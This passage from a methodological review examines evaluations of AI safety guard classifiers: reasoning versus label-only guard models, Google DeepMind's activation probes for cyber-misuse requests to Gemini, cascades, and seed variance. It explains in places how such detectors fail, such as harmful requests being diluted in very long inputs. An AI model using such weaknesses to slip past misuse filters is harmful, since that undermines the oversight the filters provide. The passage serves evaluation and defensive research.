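Na also tried to explain why the reasoning made no difference. When the reasoning model regenerated its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe on the model's internal activations put the average probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is in effect fixed before the model starts to write, and that the reasoning is a justification added afterwards.

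*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a later study of guard models for text and images, found even fewer changes. Across five repetitions, 2.5% of its reasoning model's verdicts on text changed.

Stable verdicts are only limited evidence that the reasoning is unnecessary, because someone who works through a long sum five times should get the same answer each time and still need the working. The probe's average could also stay constant while individual cases move in opposite directions. On the other hand, GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's training examples, so a model that imitates them may well learn to justify verdicts rather than reach them. Reasoning trained by rewarding correct verdicts, as in GuardReasoner-Omni, might work differently, but Na did not test it.

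A more direct test compares verdicts with and without reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data and measured an average accuracy of 80.56% when it reasoned and 76.92% when it answered directly. In a related analysis, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless examples when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and caused 63 new false alarms.

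This doesn't contradict Na's main result, because Chegini and colleagues appear to have used the same trained weights for both tests. Their model was trained to reason before answering but had to answer directly in one test, much like the "Direct" variant of LLaDA-Guard. *DT-Guard* (2026) reports that a guard model trained fully on written reasoning gets worse when it skips the reasoning. The 3.6-point gap may therefore reflect a mismatch between training and testing. Some of it could also come from the fixed threshold of 0.5, since the model ranked the examples better overall when it answered directly.

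Reasoning could also help during training even if the finished model never writes it out. The 4-billion-parameter DT-Guard learns from reasoning on selected examples but outputs only labels, and its developers found that this selective training improved performance. The guard model in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) learns from written explanations, then compresses them into internal steps. Na's verdict-only models had no reasoning in training or in use, so we can't tell from that study whether these methods would beat them. If they did, the reasoning examples would be worth producing for training, but the model still wouldn't need to write out its reasoning for every input.

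### Unequal tuning effort

Even a comparison with the same model and data can be unfair if the developers put more effort into tuning one version. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their F1 varies between training settings following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that picks the best of 20 settings for its own method but tries only one for the baseline will find its method ahead by 1.9 points on average. If it picks the best of five for the baseline, the expected gap is still 0.7. The expected gap falls to zero only when both methods get the same number of trials. Repeating the chosen settings with more seeds doesn't remove this bias, because every repeat uses the same well-tuned or poorly tuned settings.

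Na's experiments give an idea of how much training settings matter. Longer training raised the encoder's F1 from 82.90 to 83.37, while a different loss function lowered it to 81.83. That 1.5-point range is more than twice the 0.63-point gap between the released GuardReasoner-1B and the verdict-only Llama.

The remedy is to give both versions the same tuning budget. The researchers fix the number of trial runs in advance and search a range of learning rates and training lengths wide enough to suit either version. They choose each version's best settings on a validation set, retrain with new seeds, and only then use the test set. In Na's design, both Llama versions shared a learning rate, so in one sense they got equal effort, but a shared setting can still suit one better than the other.

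The two versions were trained on the same examples, but their data budgets differed because the reasoning version also learned from hundreds of tokens of GPT-4o's text for each example. A team training without reasoning could spend the money for that text on more labelled examples. Training time also differed. In GuardReasoner's tests, both stages together took about 50% longer than label-only training for the 1B model.

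Models of different sizes are best compared at equal running time. The 1B GuardReasoner took 26.6 milliseconds per query with reasoning, while the label-only 8B model took 13.9. A developer who has time for the small model's reasoning could therefore run a much larger model without reasoning instead. The study's 8B label-only baselines were too weak to show which is the better use of that time.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard model. The formula behind this estimate charges the reasoning model for a full pass over the input at every token it writes. In practice, language models store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new token costs roughly as much as one input token. For an input of 500 tokens and 250 tokens of reasoning, the ratio is then

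(500 + 250) × 1.24 / (500 × 0.395) ≈ 4.7.

For a 50-token input it is about 19. The hundredfold figure is more plausible for delay, because a model writes its tokens one at a time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also reports that its label-only model is about two orders of magnitude faster. The difference can be much smaller when many queries run at once. GuardReasoner-1B took only about three times as long per query as the label-only model of the same size.

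### Where reasoning may be worth its cost

Na limits the claim to accuracy and robustness on standard moderation benchmarks, and to reasoning that a model learns through fine-tuning. The study does not cover guard models that use tools or that check their answers with a separate verifier.

A written rationale also helps a human moderator check the decision, a benefit that F1 doesn't measure. Na suggests producing one only on request. That would avoid most of the extra computation, but the rationale would be an explanation after the fact. If Na is right about how these models decide, the reasoning they write before the verdict is also largely an explanation after the fact.

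Liu and colleagues tried to measure the benefit to human reviewers. Three annotators rechecked cases where GuardReasoner's verdict differed from the benchmark label, and they could see the verdict and its explanation. After they corrected the labels, the 8B model's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. This suggests that the explanations can help people find labelling errors, but the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent mistakes, and persuasive explanations may have swayed them. A fairer test would include a second group of annotators who saw no explanations. Liu and colleagues call the exercise a crude proxy for explainability.

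Na expects reasoning to improve accuracy where a decision takes several steps, for example when a policy combines several rules or the model has to look something up. The benchmarks in the study contain little of this. A single linear projection of the encoder's internal representation already separates harmful from harmless inputs well, with an AUC of 0.926. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.)

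Images may be another exception. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the reasoning model scored better overall than the label-only one, but its lead came from two image-only test sets. The paper suggests that these sets are difficult because the model has to perceive what the image shows. Describing the image in words might help with that. If so, a short description could work as well as a full chain of reasoning.

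## Comparing a complex classifier with the best simple one

When developers remove a component, they compare their classifier with an incomplete copy that nobody would deploy. A team that had to do without the component would spend the money it saved on something else, such as a larger model or more labelled data. To find out whether a complex classifier is needed, researchers have to compare it with the best simple one that costs the same.

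### The cost-accuracy frontier

A design is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other design, and no mixture of designs, achieves a lower error for the same cost or less. Take these invented classifiers:

| Design | Cost per input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1 | 4.0% |
| Small guard model | 20 | 3.0% |
| Complex guard model without its reasoning step | 30 | 3.6% |
| Complex guard model | 60 | 2.9% |
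| Large guard model | 100 | 2.0% |

Removing the reasoning step raises the error rate from 2.9% to 3.6%, so an ablation would show a gain of 0.7 points from reasoning. But the small guard model is cheaper and more accurate than the version without reasoning, so it is the better comparison. The complex classifier costs three times as much as the small guard model, and its error rate is only 0.1 points lower.

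A mixture of the small and large guard models beats the complex guard model on both cost and error, although no single design in the table does. A service that sends a random half of its inputs to the small model and the rest to the large one has an average cost of 60 per input and an error of 2.5%. The frontier therefore consists of straight lines from the probe to the small guard model and from there to the large one, and the complex model lies above it.

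To place a real classifier on such a chart, researchers need to test every design on the same data and tune each threshold for the same objective. They should also tune the simple designs as carefully as the complex one. The cost should be the average per input over realistic traffic. If a cascade's first stage costs 1 per input and passes 5% of inputs to a second stage that costs 100, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. Researchers have to measure the cascade's error in a test, because it depends on which inputs the first stage passes on. Training and labelling are mostly one-off costs, so it is best to report them separately or spread them over the inputs the classifier will handle before it is next retrained.

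### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published such a comparison for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. Each probe reads activations from one layer, about halfway through the protected model. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

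The main difficulty is length. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, but users can send Gemini about a million tokens at once, and a harmful request may be a tiny part of that. The probes differ in how they combine information from many tokens:

- The linear probe gives each token a score, which is a weighted sum of its activations, and averages the scores over the whole input. A short harmful request in a long document barely moves the average.
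- The attention probe passes the activations through a small network and learns which tokens should count for more in the average. This helps, but only up to a point. Suppose one suspicious token gets an attention score of 8 and all others get 0. Its weight relative to each of the others is e⁸ ≈ 2,981, so it makes up 75% of the average in a 1,000-token input but only 0.3% in a million-token input.
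- The rolling-window probe computes the attention-weighted average within a short window, slides the window along the input and keeps the highest result. Extra text can no longer dilute the signal, although every additional window is another chance of a false alarm.

The researchers also prompted three Gemini models to act as classifiers. None of the eight alternative prompts they tried produced both fewer false positives and fewer missed attacks than the original, which is some evidence that this baseline was reasonably strong.

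The comparison scored each classifier by a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A classifier with an overall error of 2% can therefore miss much more than 2% of attacks if it rarely flags ordinary traffic, so the overall error is not the share of inputs it gets wrong.

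| Classifier | Weighted test error | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.18% | Very little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | A language-model call for every input |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | Very little |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 2.64% | Very little |
| Rolling-window probe with "MultiMax" scoring | 2.50% | Very little |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 22 times the training cost |
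| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | A language-model call for every input |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | A language-model call for every input |

MultiMax scoring uses the highest value from any single token instead of a windowed average. The researchers chose the version without MultiMax for further experiments because its results were less uncertain.

In the paper's table, the rolling-window probe with MultiMax scoring has an error of 2.50%, which is lower than Gemini Flash Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the probe outperforms all the language models. Flash and Pro had lower errors even though, unlike every probe, they had no threshold tuned to the weighted error.

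The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, in which a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the selected probe did beat all three Gemini models. Its error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro, the best of the three. The MultiMax version's error was 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's. Readers checking a claim like this against the table should also check which version of the metric the table uses.

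The overall errors are hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine error rates in the table, each counted once, gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. The researchers must have counted some groups of test data differently, but Flash has the lower error either way.

### Better data or a better architecture

The ordinary attention probe did badly mainly because it missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs. Training the same probe on long inputs lowered its overall error from 3.53% to 2.38%. Changing the architecture to a rolling window instead, while still training on short inputs, lowered the error to 2.64%. Either change removes most of the same weakness, so each can largely substitute for the other.

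A removal study could easily hide this redundancy. Removing the window might barely change the error of a probe trained on long inputs, but it raises the error of one trained on short inputs by about 0.9 points. The researchers did not report a rolling-window probe trained on long inputs, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

Training on long inputs is expensive because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Once trained, the probe is no more expensive to run than one trained on short inputs. Whether the 22-fold training cost matters depends on how often the developers retrain, which they must do whenever the protected model changes. The better architecture avoids that cost, but researchers had to find it first, and not every plausible design worked. One probe that used MultiMax in both training and scoring, with 20 attention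 heads, had an overall error of 38.14%, mostly because it flagged long harmless inputs.

The researchers also searched for architectures automatically with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After about 2,500 candidates, the search produced a more elaborate probe with an error of 2.53%. That is 0.11 percentage points lower than the selected probe's error, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The search produced a good probe with little human design work, but there is no sign that it is better than the simpler one.

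### When a cascade beats both of its parts

The cascade is the clearest case for added complexity in these experiments. The probe scores every input, clears those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to Gemini.

To find the best pairs of thresholds, the researchers started from a system that sends every input to Gemini. They then had the probe classify the clearest cases at either end of its ranking, at each step choosing the end that added the least error per Gemini call avoided. Some steps reduced the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Gemini was wrong. The best cascade therefore had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, and sending more inputs to Gemini beyond that point increased the error.

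A simple average can't explain this. For the error bars, the researchers approximated the cascade's error as

(1 − f) × probe error + f × Gemini error,

where f is the share of inputs that go to Gemini. For f = 8%, this gives 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 ≈ 2.59%, barely better than the probe. No weighted average of the two can be lower than 2.04%. The formula describes a system that picks inputs for Gemini at random, whereas the cascade picks the ones on which the probe is unsure.

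It also helps if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Their linear probe was nearly as robust as the small external classifiers, and combining it with one of them improved robustness further while reducing compute. A second guard model of the same kind as the first may therefore add less than a component that works differently and uses less compute.

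Google DeepMind's cascade needs little extra computation, though the exact amount is unclear. The researchers label the best version as sending 8% of inputs to Flash, but give a figure of about 3% in an appendix. If those inputs are of average length, the cascade needs between 3% and 8% of the computation of running Flash on everything, plus the probe. It would need more if the uncertain inputs tend to be long. Developers also have to maintain two stages.

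The advantage over Flash alone is less certain than the saving. Most of the confidence intervals on the cost-accuracy chart overlap. The researchers also plotted the curves by varying the thresholds and measuring the error on the test data, which makes the lowest point look somewhat better than it should. Pro, the larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of its longer reasoning.

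Mixing designs at random, as in the invented example above, is less suitable for security because an attacker could resend the same request until it reached the weaker classifier. The cascade with the lowest error needs no randomness, since its two thresholds determine the route of every input.

### How strong the simple baseline is

All of these comparisons depend on how good the simple classifiers are, and the linear probe's 6.18% may make linear methods look weaker than they are. The researchers also tested their probes on ordinary classification tasks, such as judging ethical statements and sorting news by topic, and compared them with a logistic regression (also a linear method) from an earlier study of probes. The median AUC was 0.983 for the attention probe, 0.951 for the logistic regression and only 0.815 for their own linear probe.

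The attention probe leads the researchers' own linear probe by 0.168 but the logistic regression by only 0.032, so about four fifths of the apparent benefit disappears with the stronger baseline. The researchers think their linear probe did badly because they had tuned the training setup for probes with at least 10 times as many parameters. The two linear methods also read different tokens, which could explain some of the gap between them. The researchers had no outside baseline like the logistic regression in the cyber tests. They also did not test a probe that reads every layer, the design that worked best for Cunningham and colleagues.

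Even a linear probe's results can depend heavily on its settings, such as which token it reads. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets they were not trained on. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, accuracy was 43% when the probe read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last token before the model's reply. On LLMail, a set of e-mail attacks, accuracy was 71% at the first position and 29% at the second. A team that tried only one position could make the linear baseline look good or bad on either dataset, depending on which one it chose.

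The Google DeepMind researchers also compared a complicated method they had developed for generating test attacks with a single-step method. The complicated method was not significantly better, so they used the single-step one.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the source of the logistic regression results, shows how much a stronger baseline can change a conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The one in *When Benchmarks Lie*, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, has 131,072 features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept people can understand. If so, a probe that uses a few relevant features should need less training data and be less affected by wrong labels than one that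 uses the raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they used five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and tried 10 settings for each method.

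They then imagined a practitioner who trains several probes, chooses the one with the best AUC on validation data and uses it on new data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test because it measures whether adding another type of probe, like an arrow to a quiver, improves the final result. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because validation data sometimes favors a worse method by chance.

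The new probes did no better on average when training data was scarce or one class was rare. With wrong labels, where validation scores are unreliable, the researchers compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit. Logistic regression did better in a similar comparison on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. In one of these tasks, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

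An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder features on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could produce a similar advantage by changing what each side was allowed to read:

| Sparse autoencoder probe reads | Baseline reads | Sparse autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of tasks |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
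| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

In the last row, the researchers used validation data to choose between the two ways of reading, and the baseline could use an attention probe to read all tokens. With these changes, more than half of the earlier wins disappeared. The paper says this experiment covered 60 tasks, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The exact win rates are uncertain with counts this small, but most of the apparent advantage came from access to more of the text.

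Other researchers have reported that sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the baselines in that work read only one token, the same imbalance as in the second row. They accept that further tuning might make sparse autoencoder probes competitive, but argue that the baselines should then be tuned just as much. They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Their result may not hold for later designs.

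The features did have some value for inspecting data. One of them fired on ungrammatical sentences and helped reveal wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On the mislabelled examples, it was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the researchers also found the labelling problem by looking at sentences where logistic regression's predictions differed from the labels. A team that wants readable features could still choose a sparse autoencoder, but the study gives little support for using one to improve accuracy.

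### Labelled data against reasoning from a policy

The simple alternative can also be a classifier trained for one task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, read a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than these models, and that training one may be preferable for complex risks.

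All six models in the tables are reasoning language models. The strongest simple baseline appears only in one sentence of the text, without a score, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is or on which policies it occurs.

Within this group, safety training helped more than model size on one internal test, in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right. Training raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score from 32.5% to 46.3% and the 20-billion-parameter model's score from 32.1% to 43.6%. These are gains of 11 to 14 points, while the larger size added less than 3. On ToxicChat, the smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one, with an F1 of 79.9 compared with 79.3.

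OpenAI also warns that the models take too much time and computation to run easily on all of a platform's content. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal version, Safety Reasoner, will check. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can step in later if the check finds a problem.

A model that reasons from a policy is most useful when the labelled examples don't exist yet. Labelling 30,000 examples at one minute each takes 500 hours, and a change of policy can make some of those labels wrong. A team with a new or frequently changing policy may reasonably choose this kind of model even though it is slower. If the policy is stable and the platform handles a lot of content, the team can spread the cost of labelling over many more decisions, and a dedicated classifier is likely to be cheaper and more accurate.

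## How much results vary between training runs

If an ablation trains a classifier once with a component and once without it, the difference in scores combines the component's effect with random variation between the runs. This variation matters more when scores usually differ widely from run to run.

### Where the variation comes from

The seed determines the random weights a probe starts from. A guard model starts from the weights of an existing language model, but any weights the developers add start at random. The seed usually also sets the order of the training examples. Even two runs with the same seed can differ slightly because, as Krishnamachari points out, graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

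Besides the seed, results depend on which training examples the developers happened to collect and which training settings their search happened to find. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation separately on five tasks, two of which involved classifying text. Drawing a new sample of the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the search for training settings. Overall, the variation was of the same order as the typical improvement from one published method to the next.

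Many researchers vary only the initial weights and keep the data and settings fixed. Their runs then share any luck in the data and settings, so averaging can't remove it. If V is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the mean of k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs would be no more precise than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights was no more precise than two independent runs on any of the five tasks. Varying everything except the search for settings gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Doing this for 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search each time.

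### Standard deviation and standard error

Na reports that LeanGuard, the small single-pass classifier, has an F1 of 82.90 ± 0.26 over three seeds. The 0.26 is a standard deviation, which describes how far individual runs tend to be from their mean. It matters most to a team that will train the classifier once and deploy the result. Running more seeds gives a better estimate of the standard deviation but doesn't make it smaller.

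The standard error describes how precisely the runs determine the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.26/√3 = 0.15. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.026.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean is wider than either figure suggests. With many runs it extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier to 4.30. The interval is then 82.90 ± 0.65, or 82.25 to 83.55, which includes GuardReasoner-3B's score of 82.50. The comparison doesn't establish that LeanGuard is better, especially since the GuardReasoner score comes from a single trained model.

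Na's benchmark table lists LeanGuard at 83.04 instead of 82.90. The higher figure is probably from a single run, because the results for corrupted labels also start from 83.04 and their chart's caption lists only one seed. The difference is only 0.14 points, but it increases LeanGuard's apparent lead over GuardReasoner-3B from 0.40 to 0.54 points.

### What Na's null result excludes

In Na's main comparison, Llama-3.2-1B had an average F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na trained each version with three seeds and reports that no standard deviation was above 0.4. Taking 0.4 for both versions gives:

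- Difference: 81.35 − 81.42 = −0.07
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.4²/3 + 0.4²/3) = 0.33
- Multiplier from the t distribution for two groups of three: 2.78
- 95% interval: −0.07 ± 0.91, or −0.98 to +0.84

The result is therefore consistent with reasoning having any effect on F1 from a drop of about 1 point to a gain of about 0.8. The interval would be narrower if the actual standard deviations were well below 0.4. It would widen to about ±1.1 if Na calculated the standard deviations by dividing by n instead of n − 1, as some software does by default. The interval also leaves out variation from the training data and settings.

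The interval is still narrow enough to exclude the 6.3-point gain from reasoning in GuardReasoner's own ablation at this size, and the 2.1 points that remain after correcting for the weak baseline. But it doesn't exclude a gain of 0.8 points, nearly as much as GuardReasoner's second training stage added.

"No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero. A study with very few runs will often produce this result even when the component helps. To show that two versions are equivalent, Krishnamachari recommends deciding before the experiment on the largest difference that would still count as "the same", then checking whether the whole interval is within that margin. A developer deciding whether to drop reasoning only needs the interval to rule out a decline in performance larger than the margin, because nobody would object if the simpler version turned out better.

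Na's result would just pass as equivalent with a margin of 1 point, but it would fail even the one-sided test with a margin of half a point. Na doesn't give a margin, and readers can't fairly choose one after seeing the interval.

Krishnamachari also gives a rule of thumb that researchers need about 8 × (s/Δ)² pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If each version has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the runs in a pair are unrelated, s is 0.57, and detecting a half-point difference takes about ten pairs. The interval around the measured difference would then be about ±0.4, so if that difference stayed at −0.07, ten pairs would be enough to rule out a half-point gain from reasoning.

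### A hundred seeds for every probe

Few researchers have the compute to train a large guard model ten times, but probes need little. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes for cyber misuse, training each design with 100 seeds. They kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data and reported its error on separate test data. The 2.64% test error of their selected probe therefore comes from the run that did best on validation data out of 100, not from a typical run.

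They then compared the chosen seed with the one that had the median validation error. Across ten designs, choosing the best seed cut the test loss by 0.003 at the median and 0.008 on average, which is 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points of weighted error. The average is higher mainly because of two designs whose results vary a lot between seeds. The table gives the test errors for one of these and for three other designs:

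| Probe | Median seed on validation data | Best seed on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Rolling window with 20 heads and MultiMax scoring | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Kramár and colleagues conclude that architecture matters far more than seed. They give a test loss of 0.064 for the linear probe and 0.025 for the best architecture. The gap of 0.039 is about 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. The 0.025 seems to come from that architecture's best seed, while the 0.064 comes from the probe's median seed. The gap is still 0.037 when both losses come from median seeds or both come from best seeds, so the conclusion holds.

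Architecture matters more than seed when choosing between a poor design and a good one, but among the best designs the two matter about equally. When the best seed was chosen for each design, two probes had slightly lower errors than the selected probe, at about 2.5% each. Their median seeds did worse, with errors of 2.9% and 3.1%, compared with 2.7% for the selected probe. A team that plans to train only once would probably do better with the selected probe, but a team that can train 100 probes and keep the best has no clear reason to prefer any of the three designs.

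Even 100 seeds capture only part of the variation. These probes process the whole training set at every step, so the order of the examples has no effect and the seed mainly sets the initial weights. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and a different 41 might have changed the results in ways that running more seeds would not show.

### Comparing the best of 100 with the best of 100

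To compare two designs, Kramár and colleagues asked how often one would win if they repeated the whole process of training 100 probes and choosing the best. Repeating it many times would be expensive, so they used the bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by resampling the results of the old one:

1. For each design, list the validation error and test error of all 100 seeds.
2. Draw 100 entries at random from the list. The same seed can come up more than once, and others may not come up at all.
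3. Find the entry with the lowest validation error and record its test error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a distribution of test errors for each design.
5. Calculate how often a test error drawn from one design's distribution is lower than one drawn from the other's.

The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe with a frequency above 0.99 and the linear probe every time. It beat the other two leading designs with frequencies of 0.51 and 0.48, where 0.5 would mean that neither design has an advantage. The study describes all three leading designs as significantly better than all the baselines, but one of them beat the attention probe with a frequency of only about 0.91, below the 0.95 threshold the researchers use elsewhere.

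These frequencies depend mostly on the test errors of about three probes of each design, not all 100. The seed with the lowest validation error appears in 63% of resamples (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and is selected whenever it appears. One of the top three seeds is selected in 95% of resamples (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Kramár and colleagues mention the problem of repeatedly selecting the same seed when they explain their error bars, for which they smoothed the results before resampling.

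A frequency near 0.5 doesn't establish that two designs are equivalent either, because it would also result if each design's error varied widely around a similar value. Resampling seeds also leaves the test set unchanged, so the frequencies don't include sampling error.

### Why the best of many looks better than it is

The last column of the table shows the results when researchers choose the seed with the lowest test error. The best attention probe had a test error of 1.8%, lower than the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A team that trained enough seeds and reported the best test result could have claimed that a simple probe outperforms a large language model. The seed that Kramár and colleagues actually chose had an error of 3.5%.

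Some of that difference may be real. The validation data had only short prompts, so the researchers couldn't use it to identify seeds that work well on long inputs. They think better validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one. But a low score on the test data can also be luck, and trying more seeds makes a lucky score more likely.

The same problem affects searches over designs. Suppose a search tries 2,500 designs that all have a true error of 3%, and each measured error varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 2,500 results will be about 3.5 standard deviations below the true value, at 1.95%. The search will appear to have cut errors by a third, even though all the designs are equally accurate.

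If the designs do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the designs' true errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the noise between training runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and both are normally distributed. On average, the real share of the lead is then 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²), or 31%. Averaging nine seeds per design reduces the noise to 0.1 points and raises the real share to 80%.

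Kramár and colleagues encountered this when they used AlphaEvolve, the program that rewrites probe designs, to evaluate about 2,500 candidates. They believe a large early drop in validation error came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to do well. The resulting programs beat the original attention probe by less on the test data than on the validation data. To reduce the noise, they ran several seeds for each candidate. They also retrained the final design with 100 seeds, as they did the other probes, which is a fairer test than the score used to select it.

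Reporting only the best run can also distort a comparison when both systems get the same number of runs. The best of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the full classifier and 0.2 for the baseline, reporting the best of three runs raises the full classifier's score by an average of 0.34 points more than the baseline's.

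### How often researchers report the variation

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked researchers with papers at the two conferences how they ran their experiments. About 36% of those at NeurIPS and 49% at ICLR replied. According to Varoquaux's summary of the survey, studies typically reported four results per model and task, and about half used a different seed for each experiment. These answers may make the field look more careful than it is, because careful researchers may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates most guard models, which are much more expensive to train than many 2019 models.

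Four runs of each version can be enough to detect a large effect. If two versions are equally good, the chance that all four runs of the first score higher than all four of the second is 1 in 70. With three runs each it is 1 in 20, and with one run each it is 1 in 2.

Conference checklists now include questions about this variation. The one in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) includes instructions to state which sources of variation the error bars cover and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. Authors can still answer "No", as in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), a paper on neural-network design that reports averages and best results over three seeds but no error bars. One paper can't show how common this is. The safety-classifier studies discussed here range from 100 seeds for Google DeepMind's probes to one seed for LR-Guard's extended error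 rates. FlexGuard's results use three seeds, with no reported spread.

### What readers can infer from a single run

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion from one run per method. They assumed researchers declare a winner when the difference is at least as large as a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations. Under this rule, researchers would declare a winner in about 10% of cases with no real improvement, and they would miss about 75% of meaningful improvements. An improvement counted as meaningful if the better method would win at least three out of four random comparisons.

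Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same rule reduced false alarms to less than 5% but increased misses to about 90%. A method that wins three out of four comparisons may be only 0.95 standard deviations better, so a precisely estimated average difference will usually fall short of the two standard deviations the rule requires. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often one method beats the other over many paired runs and allowing for the uncertainty in that count. In their simulations, this gave about 5% false alarms and 30% misses.

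Readers who have only one run of each version can use an estimate of the spread from a similar study. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, Na's upper limit, chance alone would produce differences of up to 1.1 points in 95% of comparisons (1.96 × √2 × 0.4). A reported gain of half a point would then be weak evidence, while a gain of 4 points would be hard to attribute to the seed. Such estimates call for some caution because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is often too low. If the scores are normally distributed, it will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time. Google DeepMind's results also show that two probes trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much they vary between runs.

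Leave-one-out tables have an additional problem because they compare every row with the same run of the full system. Suppose a classifier has six useless components, and its developers train the full system and the six reduced versions once each. All seven have the same expected score, so the full system has a 1 in 7 chance of scoring highest, and if it does, every component appears to help. If the six comparisons were independent, the chance would be only 1 in 64. If the developers trained the full system several times and kept the best run, misleading tables would be even more common.

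Testing one trained classifier on several test sets doesn't rule out a lucky run, because a lucky run may do well on all of them. Results from separately trained models are more convincing. In GuardReasoner's ablation, the models trained with reasoning scored higher at all three model sizes, which would happen by chance 1 time in 8 if reasoning made no difference. But repeating a comparison can't correct a flaw present in every repeat, such as GuardReasoner's weak label-only baselines.

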